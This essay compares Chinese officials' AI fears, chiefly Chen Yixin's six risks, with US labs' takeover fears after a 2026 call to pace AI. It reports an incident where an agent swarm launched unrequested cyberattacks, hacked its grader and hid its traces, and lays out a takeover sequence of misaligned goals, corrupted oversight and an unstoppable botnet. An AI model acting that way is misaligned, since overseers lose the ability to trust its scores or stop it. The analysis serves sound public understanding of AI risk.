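# How Chinese views of AI catastrophe differ from those of US labs after Anthropic's September 2026 call to slow down

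## The September 2026 call to slow AI and China's first response

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the US company that makes the AI model Claude, published an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Two days later a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, answering a question about the essay, warned against "fearmongering". Many people at the US companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, fear that AI systems will pursue goals of their own and escape human control. Chinese officials warn mostly about what people and governments might do with AI, such as spreading hostile propaganda, stealing secrets or shutting China out of the technology. But Chinese policy documents also name the loss of human control as a risk, so the two sets of fears overlap more than this exchange suggests.

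### From the staff statement to the essay

The essay followed more than six weeks of public pressure from inside the AI companies. On 28 July, employees of several of them released *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement addressed to the US government. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Because competition discourages any single company or country from slowing down alone, they asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. The request was fairly modest, since the signatories wanted a slowdown to be possible but did not promise one.

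The statement carried weight because of who signed it. GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list in *Pacing the Frontier* on the day of release and counted 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. By 2 August, 1,324 people had signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had also signed. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters on 29 July that he had discussed "the need to pace it" with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped with the petition's wording.

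A much blunter warning came on 8 September, when Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on X. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. He accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He said the people building AI believe that it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives and senior researchers voice this fear more freely in private than to the press.

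Less than 90 minutes later, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. (Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.) Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduced both posts on 14 September, when the resignation post already had 170 million views.

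Companies that sell AI gain when people believe it is powerful, so people often suspect that warnings from inside these companies are advertising. That suspicion doesn't fit Coxon well, because he left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It is more plausible for Amodei, and critics in both countries soon raised it.

Amodei published the essay on his website that Saturday, four days after the resignation. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI models, backed it almost at once, as Puel (2026) noted the same day in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. Policymakers reacted less uniformly, according to White in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Amodei had changed his position. Puel recalls that in January he had already described AI as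 an existential risk, but thought slowing down was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on while democracies held back.

### What "pacing the frontier" asks for

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two developments changed his mind. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI does more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. A swarm of agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks, launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for on targets unrelated to their task. The agents also tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance, and Puel adds that they hid their traces. Nobody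 was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei argues that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, since milder cases have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Pacing, as Amodei uses the word, does not mean a halt to training or to technical progress. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He sets out three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

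1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, from an organisation such as METR, continuing access of the kind its employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Some forms of agreement raise legal problems, he concedes, and would need government support.
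3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and asked governments to require them to do the same. Puel says this is the first time a lab has bound itself to unilateral measures, but calls the measures modest. They do seem modest, because evaluators can tell the public whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down but don't slow anything themselves. The slowdown would come from the agreement among companies in democratic countries, and that agreement did not exist in September.

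The essay also answers an old objection to slowing down, that it is unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models then could not act coherently in the world, deceive people to any great extent or carry out cyberattacks. He compares studying those models to learn about dangerous AI to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can now study the behaviour that worries them, because current models show it. He believes an extra year or two of this work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

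Amodei has since proposed five principles for AI laws in a second essay, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed on 2 December in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The principles cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, the embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself.

### The part about China

Amodei wants China's cooperation but also wants to hold back its AI development. He writes, "Global pacing will require cooperation with China" (quoted in Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, Associated Press). *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asks the US government to block sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China, pursue smugglers, and stop Chinese developers from using foreign data centres remotely.

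A limit that Amodei places on the whole plan connects the two requests. According to Bauschard's (2026) summary in *The Race to What?*, democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. A nine-month lead would allow a slowdown of at most nine months. By that reasoning, delaying Chinese developers gives American ones more time for safety work, so the chip restrictions become part of the safety plan. Anthropic already supported such restrictions. In May it had published two scenarios for 2028 and argued that democracies hold a substantial lead in compute, the processing power needed to develop frontier models, and should avoid helping the Party catch up.

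Amodei says a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger for the United States and ...", and gives two reasons in the passage that Bauschard quotes. The first is that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that he says US companies are "carefully preventing". The second is that, if those projects kept their AI under control, China could use it to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-controlled drones.

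Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that in China the same systems will stay obedient to the state. This criticism is only partly fair, since the quoted passage begins with the possibility that Chinese systems do not stay obedient. Bauschard's question about what a "lead" means is stronger. To produce and use drones, a country with a better model still has to find the minerals, build the factories, supply the energy and train the military units, and it can be ahead in some of these and behind in others. The case for slowing only as far as the lead allows depends on measuring that lead, and the word could refer to several different things.

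### How US labs think a takeover could happen

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Takeover is the extreme form, in which AI systems with their own goals disempower or kill people. The researchers and executives who warn of takeover describe it as a sequence of steps, though they rarely set out all the steps in one place.

The feared catastrophe starts with AI that speeds up AI research. As long as people do the research, their working speed limits how fast models improve. When models do it, each generation helps build the next, and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* fear that AI could then advance faster than people can understand it. Coxon expects the result to be "superhuman systems that can hack anything", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). The AI that Amodei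 described in January in *The Adolescence of Technology* could seize more than even a very capable program that only answers questions, because it can use every interface open to a person who works at a computer. It can order materials, direct experiments and give instructions to humans, and it can work on a task for weeks.

Next, such a system has goals that differ from those its developers intended. Developers shape a model's goals indirectly, by rewarding some behaviour during training and discouraging other behaviour, so the model may learn something other than what they meant to teach. The attack on the grader in the Hugging Face incident shows the kind of gap they worry about: a high score was supposed to indicate good work, but the agents pursued the score itself. Amodei describes the swarm as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success,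 although nobody had given that success priority over the limits of the task.

Oversight fails next, because people check a model by testing it, reading records of its actions and scoring its work, and a model that tampers with the scoring or hides its traces corrupts that evidence. Rapid development makes this worse, since evaluators need time to understand one model before the next arrives. Hubinger has admitted that there is no plan for aligning superintelligence. If alignment has failed and nobody can tell, there is no obvious moment at which to intervene.

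The last stage is irreversible. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months of his essay, between March and September 2027, a swarm like the one in the incident but more capable could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He estimates that it could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and he expects the scale to grow as AI becomes more powerful unless developers build the necessary guardrails. Software running on so many machines in so many countries could not be shut down from one place. Coxon goes further and warns of systems that "acquire real power and resources" and could use them against humanity.

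The evidence gets weaker with each step in this sequence. Companies already report that research is accelerating. There has been a real incident involving misaligned goals and damaged oversight, though it was small and people recovered from it. The global botnet is a forecast by one well-placed person, who gave a date for it. The final step, from hijacked computers to the death of everyone, rests on the judgement of researchers like Coxon and Hubinger, and Hubinger's own figure leaves up to a 90% chance that it does not happen within the decade. Even a 10% chance of extinction would be an extraordinary risk for an industry to accept, which is why people who agree about the uncertainty can disagree completely about what to do.

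### Misuse is a separate danger

The same laboratories also warn about misuse, meaning harm that people do with AI. Amodei lists loss of control separately from "misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism", and adds serious economic disruption. Willison records that when Anthropic set out its position on open-weight models in July, Amodei again stressed cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments with models stronger than American ones. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run or alter the models.

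Misuse and loss of control differ in whose purpose the harm serves. A criminal who orders an agent to break into a hospital's network is misusing it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident broke into systems without any such order, which was a loss of control. The victim might not notice the difference, but the remedies are quite different. Making agents refuse harmful orders, restricting who can use them and catching offenders all help against misuse. These measures do little about an agent that acts without orders. To prevent that, developers need better training methods, better monitoring and, Amodei argues, more time.

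The distinction also applies to Amodei's case against China. The military danger he describes is misuse, because a government would be directing the drones that help it dominate its rivals. Only his fear of careless Chinese developers concerns loss of control. A Chinese reader could accept all his warnings about runaway AI and still object to his portrayal of China as the misuser.

### What Beijing answered

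The first responses from China came within two days, in an already tense week. A few days before the essay, three US security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models by distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping planned to meet on 24 September, with AI governance among the likely topics. Castillo and Chan report that on Sunday 13 September Trump played down the calls for his administration to slow AI, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins".

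On Monday 14 September a journalist asked the foreign ministry about the essay at its regular press conference. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, to nobody's benefit. Guo's remarks, as quoted by Castillo and Chan, do not dismiss takeover risk. He did not say that AI will stay under control, or that researchers who fear otherwise are wrong. He mentioned fearmongering together with confrontation and competition, in response to an essay that calls a Chinese lead a grave danger. Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026), a later version of Castillo and Chan's report, also presents the ministry as reacting to the call to curb China's capabilities, and treats that call as one part of a wider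 argument for slowing down.

State media were harsher. A Sunday editorial in the newspaper Global Times treated the essay as a plan to contain China. The next day, the paper's news report *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted an expert who called Amodei's rhetoric "hostile" and "groundless" and attributed it to commercial motives. American critics have made a related point. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf objects to the industry policing itself, however sincere its leaders are. A commercial motive would be a reason to want someone other than Anthropic to set the pace, but it has no bearing on whether the agents attacked those computers.

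At least one Chinese developer reacted with more unease about AI itself. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, published a blog post on 13 September that spread widely. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of it. Liu expects AI to match or surpass his own specialist programming within a year. He keeps working on it because other companies would build the same systems without him, which is close to the competitive trap that the American signatories described in July. But the future he dreads is one in which a few companies keep the best AI for a small minority, and he especially does not want Anthropic to be one of them.

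### Who speaks for China

Liu speaks for himself. Official statements differ in authority too, and English-language news reports often put "Beijing" or "China" in front of all of them. These are the bodies that matter most for the debate about AI dangers:

| Body | Role | How much a statement counts for |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | Conducts diplomacy; its spokespeople answer journalists at regular briefings | The government's official line towards other countries. The ministry does not run domestic AI policy, and an answer at a briefing creates no rule |
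| Ministry of State Security | China's main civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence agency, headed by Chen Yixin | Good evidence of which threats the security leadership takes seriously, above all when the minister signs the text. It is not law |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Regulates the internet, including AI services open to the public; publishes the magazine *China Cyberspace* | Its regulations bind companies. Articles in its magazine do not, though they can show which way officials are thinking |
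| Commerce ministry | Handles trade disputes and export controls | The official position on chips, sanctions and the distillation charges |
| State media | *People's Daily* is the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee; *Global Times* belongs to the same group and has a more combative style | A major *People's Daily* commentary can convey the leadership's view. A *Global Times* editorial shows what the Party is content to see in print, and often goes further than diplomats do |

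Xi Jinping and the Party's central leadership outrank all of these. Xi has called for a global framework for governing AI, according to Castillo and Chan, and a ministry would be reluctant to depart from that. Guo's appeal for everyone to work together matches Xi's position, so it is weak evidence of how the foreign ministry itself ranks the dangers of AI.

A spokesperson's sentence prepared for foreign journalists ten days before a summit is a poor guide to what Chinese officials fear. Longer texts written for readers at home are better evidence, and one was already in circulation when Guo spoke. In that recent article, Chen Yixin called for China to speed up building a system for "preventing and managing AI security risks".

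## The two commentaries and the Chinese essay behind them

Chen's article appeared on Sunday 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, in *China Cyberspace*, the magazine of the Chinese internet regulator. By Wednesday two articles abroad had contrasted China's fears with those of the US labs. One was a Bloomberg Opinion column by Catherine Thorbecke, republished by the Singaporean broadcaster Channel NewsAsia. The other appeared on the Swiss news site watson.ch, under a German headline meaning "Now even China is afraid of AI, but for a different reason". The contrast fits Chen's article, which lists six risks but not AI escaping human control. It fits China as a whole less well, because other officials had named that danger only weeks earlier.

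### Thorbecke's argument

Thorbecke (2026) writes in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that Beijing's "more immediate nightmare" is that people will use AI to tear society apart, long before any rogue agents kill everyone. Her main evidence is Chen's essay, which she notes doesn't mention human extinction. As she reads him, Chen worries most that deepfakes (fabricated video or audio), influence operations and cognitive warfare (an adversary's attempts to change what a population believes and how it acts) could ruin social stability. She identifies his second concern as cyber threats that make it easier to collect sensitive and personal information.

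Thorbecke is harsher about the Americans. She calls "pace the frontier" an "incredibly hollow phrase" and thinks few people know what it means. In her view, a vague call to slow down is a feeble answer if the companies really believe that self-improving AI could end humanity. She would rather they spent less on building a "machine God" and more on keeping people from abusing the products they already have. She argues that governments should demand as much openness as possible about the risks companies see now, and shouldn't accept disclosures that arrive months after an incident.

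Thorbecke proposes that the two countries share information about dangers they both already recognise. Her example is a demonstration in which a Californian security company used AI tools to attack WeChat, the Chinese app with more than a billion users, and its owner, Tencent, quickly fixed the flaw. She doubts that Beijing would accept a pause ordered by Washington. On the day Chen's essay came out, Xi told a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in New Delhi that AI needs a "consensus-based" framework, which Thorbecke takes to mean that the United States should not set the rules alone. She thinks sharing warnings might not stop the race, but would make it less reckless and help prepare the two countries for harder discussions.

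The charge of hollowness fits the slogan better than it fits Amodei's essay. His first step is to let outside evaluators work inside the companies and report incidents, which is close to the openness Thorbecke wants. She credits him with writing that the public deserves to know what is going on, but never mentions the evaluators. Amodei also isn't asking for a pause. His plan for China would have been easier to criticize, because he doesn't explain how democracies would win the cooperation of a government whose AI industry they are trying to hold back.

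Thorbecke's smaller proposal avoids that problem, since a company can warn Tencent about a software flaw without anyone agreeing on how fast AI should advance. But it would do less to prevent an AI takeover. Fixing software leaves a runaway agent with fewer targets, but it doesn't show whether the agent has the goals its developers intended.

The Straits Times published Thorbecke's column as *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) on 15 September. The website Jewish World Review carried it the same day, and Channel NewsAsia published it as a commentary the next morning. All three versions are the same columnist's reading of one essay.

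### The German-language version

*Jetzt hat sogar China Angst vor KI* (Pejakovic, 2026) appeared on watson.ch on 16 September. According to the summary under its headline, US tech bosses warn that humanity will be wiped out, while Beijing's Party cadres worry about staying in power. Watson.ch took the article from another Swiss outlet, schweizheute.ch, and does not label it as opinion.

The German daily taz had published a nearly identical summary the previous afternoon, above a report from Seoul by Kretschmer (2026), *Auch Chinas KP-Führung fürchtet Kontrollverlust durch KI*. The resemblance is too close to be a coincidence, and one article may well derive from the other. But matching summaries don't prove that the articles under them are the same, and the two sites credit different people, so naming Fabian Kretschmer as the author of the watson.ch article would be a guess.

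The small differences between the two versions affect the meaning. In taz, the cadres worry "in erster Linie" (primarily) about their own power. The watson.ch summary omits those words, so staying in power looks like their only worry. The taz headline translates as "China's Communist Party leadership also fears loss of control through AI". In the American debate, "loss of control" refers to people losing control of AI, but judging by the summary below the headline, taz means the Party losing control of China. A reader who knows the American debate could easily take the headline as news that the two sides agree.

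The phrase "now even China" on watson.ch is also misleading, because Chinese officials had been warning about AI for years. Liu Zhen's *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China’s infrastructure* (2023) reports that Chen warned of AI-driven cognitive warfare in a September 2023 article. Two months later, his ministry published its own list of AI dangers, which Akin Gump's *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023) summarises as data theft, cyberattacks, and risks to the economy and the military. Cai reported at the time that the ministry thought AI might "fundamentally change the existing national security landscape in the near future". The fears in the 2026 essay are therefore mostly old and did not come from the American calls for a slowdown.

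Thorbecke, Pejakovic and Kretschmer all observe China from outside. Thorbecke corresponded with the security researchers behind the WeChat demonstration, but she relies on published statements for the Chinese government's views. Outsiders often have to do this, and it means their conclusions about what Chinese officials fear can be no better than their reading of what those officials chose to publish.

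### What kind of text Chen wrote

Chen signed the essay as minister of state security and secretary of the ministry's Party committee, so it carries his authority but not the force of law. Caixin reproduced it late on the evening of publication as *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* ("State security minister Chen Yixin writes on AI governance", 2026). David Cowhig's English translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), followed within hours. It renders the essay's title as a call for a strong security barrier around AI and for the technology's orderly development.

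Chen's essay probably wasn't a response to Amodei, despite the timing. Chen had written for the same magazine in September 2023 and September 2025, so an essay in September 2026 looks routine. A long text signed by a minister and printed in a government magazine is also unlikely to have been prepared quickly. Thorbecke writes that Chen published his essay "separately" from China's reaction to the American warnings.

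Chen's essay is also about promoting AI, as the second half of its title indicates. He opens by calling AI the main arena of global technological competition and a new arena for rivalry between major powers. He then quotes Xi's instruction to keep hold of the initiative in both developing and governing AI, and sets out eight points from Xi's statements that officials should study. The first is that AI is a strategic industry that belongs in the overall plan for national development. The second is that China should mobilise resources nationwide and rely on its own technology, with innovation as the main driving force and security as the minimum requirement. The third concerns the well-being of all humanity. When Chen introduces the risks, he tells readers to recognise the dangers but also to see the opportunities and seize them early. Amodei wrote to persuade people that AI is advancing too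 fast, whereas Chen takes rapid development for granted and asks how China can stay secure while it happens.

### The six risks, and what the commentaries leave out

The Chinese financial site 金融界 (JRJ) printed Chen's list of risks the next day in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* ("China's minister of state security: AI development brings six major risks and challenges", 2026). The risks appear here in Chen's order, next to Thorbecke's treatment of each.

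| | Chen's risk | In Thorbecke's column |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Political security: hostile forces use AI to mass-produce rumours and propaganda against the political system | Yes, as a threat to social stability |
| 2 | Cyberattacks: AI makes it cheap and easy to find software flaws and attack critical infrastructure | Yes, but merged with the theft of data |
| 3 | Leaked secrets: foreign spies collect data with AI, and careless users send it abroad | Yes, but merged with cyberattacks |
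| 4 | Technological monopoly: countries with a lead in AI restrict other countries' access to it | Only in a remark that no country should monopolise AI |
| 5 | Social governance: biased algorithms, abuse of personal data and unclear responsibility outpace the law | No |
| 6 | Warfare: the side with the better algorithms gains the initiative on the battlefield | No |

Thorbecke's account of the list is accurate but selective, and it makes Chen sound more like a worried regulator than a security chief. She omits the military risk. She also reduces Chen's complaint about monopoly, which is directed at countries that use export controls and blacklists in the name of national security, to a "thinly veiled jab" at the United States. The two governments are least likely to cooperate on these parts of the list. They don't help her column's argument for cooperation, but playing them down makes cooperation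 look more likely than it is.

Her phrase "social stability" is also milder than Chen's warning of a direct threat to "political security, institutional security and ideological security". In Chinese official language, political security means the safety of Communist Party rule, the socialist system and the official ideology. The German summaries are closer to the source here because they mention the Party's hold on power. Sacha Halter reads the essay the same way in a commentary published with its French translation, *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* (Puel, 2026), and thinks the Party worries mostly about what AI could do to its control of the political process.

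The German summaries are wrong about the rest of the list. Foreign hackers, spies and better-armed enemies would worry the security minister of any large country, whatever party ran it. Amodei shares some of these fears. He warns of cyberattacks, and his scenario of AI-controlled Chinese drones dominating the democracies roughly mirrors Chen's military risk. One could argue, probably without objection from Chen, that a Chinese minister regards every threat to the state as a threat to the Party. "Staying in power" would then cover everything from deepfakes to air defence, and would no longer explain how Chinese fears differ from American ones.

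### Whether Chen mentions extinction or loss of control

Chen doesn't mention extinction in any of the six risks, which agrees with Thorbecke's statement about the essay. Loss of control isn't one of the six either, although a few passages come close to it. Chen writes that cyber conflict has become fully automated, with AI fighting AI, but the attackers he describes are countries and organisations that use these systems deliberately. He also warns that someone could remotely take over the permissions that open-source agents such as the popular "Lobster" have on a user's device, but in that case the owner loses control of the agent to another person. Under social governance, he expects opaque algorithms and automated decisions to cause bias and disputes over who is responsible. In Chen's list, AI is dangerous because of the people who use it or because institutions haven't caught up with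 it.

This way of thinking extends beyond the security ministry. On 7 September People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, ran a commentary on one of Xi's favourite comparisons, in which AI is a "thousand-li horse", a legendary horse that can cover a huge distance in a day. *读懂人工智能的“千里马之喻”* (2026) says that AI has no will of its own, and that whether it creates value or risk depends on the people who use it, their methods and their aims. This strongly supports Thorbecke's view. But the same paragraph warns that a horse without reins may become a wild horse that has escaped human control, and the commentary later calls for timely measures against loss of control.

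Other officials had been more direct. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a deputy bureau director at the internet regulator, listed five AI risks at a press conference. The second was a leap in model capabilities that is overturning older approaches to safety and bringing a risk of "extreme loss of control", according to 钛媒体's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site TMTPost. Wang's agency publishes the magazine that printed Chen's essay twelve days later. In July Xi had told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026).

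Halter points out that Chen reuses phrases from that speech, so Chen knew what Xi had said about control. A minister who follows Xi's wording so closely probably doesn't reject the idea that AI could escape control. He more likely left it off his list because his ministry hunts spies and subversives, and a runaway AI system has no foreign agency behind it. Whatever his reason, Chen's list is too little evidence for Thorbecke's conclusion about "Beijing". If she had started from Wang's list, she could have written a column about how much Chinese and American fears have in common.

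### What Chen proposes

Chen proposes both stricter governance and more development. He opens the essay by asking China to build its system for guarding against AI risks faster. Caixin's summary above the text links this work to raising the standard of AI governance and to China's current five-year plan, which calls for modernising the national security system. The economic points Chen takes from Xi are also relevant, because a country that relies on its own technology is less exposed to foreign restrictions. Thorbecke reports that Chen also wants countries to cooperate on AI risks and prevent any one of them from monopolising the technology.

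Slowing down does not obviously fit this programme. Amodei wants more time for safety research, but one of Chen's six risks is technological dependence itself, which a slowdown would worsen if it froze the present order and left China behind the United States. Cowhig notes that China intends to advance on every front despite its worries, and cites the "AI Plus" initiative, a national strategy for spreading AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare and government.

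### Whether the order of the list shows priority

Thorbecke calls propaganda Chen's "top concern" and places cyber threats second. Chen numbers his risks, but he doesn't say that the first is the gravest, and his wording doesn't put them in descending order of seriousness. Each heading in 金融界's text starts with an adverb of similar strength, such as "systemically" or "structurally", and the strongest, "fundamentally", starts the last heading, on warfare.

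Chen's earlier writing gives a mixed answer. *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang, 2025) reports that in 2025 he condemned countries that suppress China's cyber technology industry and block its international cooperation, and called this the greatest external risk to China's cybersecurity. So Chen does sometimes rank dangers explicitly. The closest equivalent in the 2026 essay, technological monopoly, is fourth. But his subject in 2025 was cybersecurity rather than AI, so he may not have changed his mind, and it would be rash to conclude that he now cares more about leaked secrets than about American export controls. Data theft came first on the ministry's own list in 2023 and has since moved to third.

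The threat Chen lists first may still be the one he considers most important. In April 2026 he published an article on threats to China in general in *Qiushi*, the Party's leading theory journal. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) lists his six categories, which begin with subversion backed from abroad and end with the technology contest between the great powers. Chen calls AI the main arena of global competition, so he presumably doesn't consider that contest the least of China's problems, and we can infer little from its place at the bottom. But both of his 2026 lists start with enemies who want to undermine the political system. This order also fits Party doctrine, because Xi's "holistic approach to national security", which Chen invokes in his opening paragraph, makes political security the foundation of every other kind. Thorbecke is probably right about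 what comes first for Chen, although the numbering alone doesn't prove it.

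## AI-made propaganda and social disorder as threats to Party rule

Chen's first risk is people using AI to turn others against the Communist Party. He blames "various hostile forces and individuals with ulterior motives" (translation from Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). He says they use generative AI to make deepfakes and written propaganda and to run an "intelligent water army". "Water army" is Chinese slang for paid commenters who pose as ordinary internet users, but in Chen's version software does the posting. Chen says the resulting rumours set people against one another, which directly threatens China's political, institutional and ideological security.

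AI matters here mainly because it makes propaganda cheap. A water army of commenters had to be paid, and moderators could easily spot a hundred accounts pasting the same message. A language model can word every comment differently at almost no cost. In a note to his translation, Cowhig describes the worry as "persuasive, differentiated and apparently human discourse" produced on an industrial scale. Adversaries who could never have hired enough fluent Chinese writers can now run such campaigns without them.

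Chen moves from the spread of rumours to the danger to the state without giving evidence that people see and believe the material, or act on it. Under this heading, he doesn't name any campaign or the country behind one. The gap in his argument is smaller in the Party's own terms, because ideological security includes people's belief in the official ideology. It suffers as soon as enough citizens stop believing the official account, even if nobody protests. Chen can therefore count the change of belief as damage, while an American researcher would probably ask whether the propaganda changed an election or started a riot.

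These are all cases of people misusing AI, so better methods for making models follow instructions would do little to stop the propagandists Chen describes and might even help them. Countering them calls for controls on what people can generate and publish, and China already had many such controls before Chen wrote.

### What 500 million users and 140 trillion tokens show

In the text that 金融界 printed, Chen introduces the first risk by saying that by June 2026 more than 500 million people in China used AI products and daily use had passed 140 trillion tokens. A token is a unit of text that a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word, and in Chinese often one or two characters.

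Dividing one figure by the other gives about 280,000 tokens per user per day, roughly the length of a very long novel. Hardly anyone chats that much, so much of the traffic must come from software, such as programs that run companies' documents through a model or agents that reread a long record of their work before each step. The figures show that AI has spread very quickly through China's economy, and Chen says nothing more about them explicitly.

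These figures don't measure propaganda. Chen doesn't estimate what share of the tokens goes into rumours, and a hostile group abroad would probably use computers outside China, whose output is unlikely to appear in a Chinese total. The number of users is also a poor measure of how many people are exposed to AI-made propaganda, because someone who has never opened an AI product can still fall for a deepfake on a video app.

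Chen doesn't mention that people who once searched for news now ask a chatbot what happened and get one answer, which is another reason the 500 million users matter. If that answer contradicts the Party's version, it weakens ideological security even when no hostile forces are involved. This would explain why so many Chinese rules apply to the companies that make chatbots, even though those companies aren't trying to overthrow the Party.

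### Opaque algorithms and slow laws

The fifth risk, to what Chen calls the system of social governance, can arise without an enemy. He begins with algorithmic "black boxes". A model's decision comes from billions of numerical settings, and even its developers often can't explain it. If the training data contain a prejudice, the model may repeat it in thousands of decisions before anyone notices. Data "poisoning", in which someone deliberately plants misleading material in the training data, has a similar effect. Chen thinks both could amplify society's existing biases.

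He adds that companies could lose users' trust by misusing personal data, which is separate from the foreign data theft on his list. Automated decisions also make it hard to say who is responsible. When a system wrongly refuses someone a loan, the bank can blame the developer, and the developer can blame whoever supplied the data.

Chen puts most emphasis on the law. He writes that legal rules, ethical principles and governance keep falling behind AI's rapid development and can't constrain it effectively. In his July speech in Shanghai, Xi had also asked how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics, a question that People's Daily quoted again in November. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen's proposals include a supervision platform that monitors AI risks and gives early warnings, stronger security reviews, and faster work on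 laws for the research, development and use of AI.

The Supreme People's Court had begun to fill one of these gaps on 7 September, six days before Chen's essay appeared, when it published an opinion on disputes involving AI. Zou Xuegeng (2026), a law professor in Beijing, summarises it in *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展* ("Using cybersecurity law to safeguard the healthy development of AI"). Unless a statute provides otherwise, someone who causes harm with AI is generally liable only if they were at fault. Judges consider how people were using the system, how autonomously it acted and how transparent it was. If a chatbot defames someone and the victim notifies the provider, the provider becomes liable if it doesn't take timely steps to stop the defamation. Zou concedes that "autonomy" and "transparency" will mean little until courts have decided more cases.

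Biased and unexplained AI decisions appear on a security minister's list of risks, but little else about this risk is specifically Chinese. European regulators worry about it too. It may still have a political side in China because, according to Cowhig's summary of the "AI Plus" plan, the government plans to use AI for city management, public safety and law enforcement. Citizens harmed by a police system's biased decision will blame the police rather than the algorithm.

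Chen's fear of disorder is more about what people believe and whether they trust institutions than about how they earn a living. Chen's list omits unemployment, although mass layoffs would be an obvious cause of social disorder and Amodei includes serious economic disruption among his fears. The "AI Plus" plan does mention employment, but under public welfare, next to cooperation between people and machines, so it presents work as something AI should improve. Chinese officials may well worry about jobs, but these two texts don't show that they do.

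### From the Arab Spring to AI

The Party has faced a similar problem before, with social media. Two days after Chen's essay, the German regional newspaper Walsroder Zeitung drew the comparison in *China will mit KI mächtiger werden* ("China wants to become more powerful with AI", 2026). In the Arab Spring, the protests that spread through the Middle East and North Africa from late 2010, social media helped frustrated young people mobilise against corrupt autocrats. According to the article, China's leaders responded at once with rigid censorship. Their paranoia later turned into self-confidence when they discovered that they could use the same platforms for political control and propaganda. The article argues that the Party is now taking the same course with AI.

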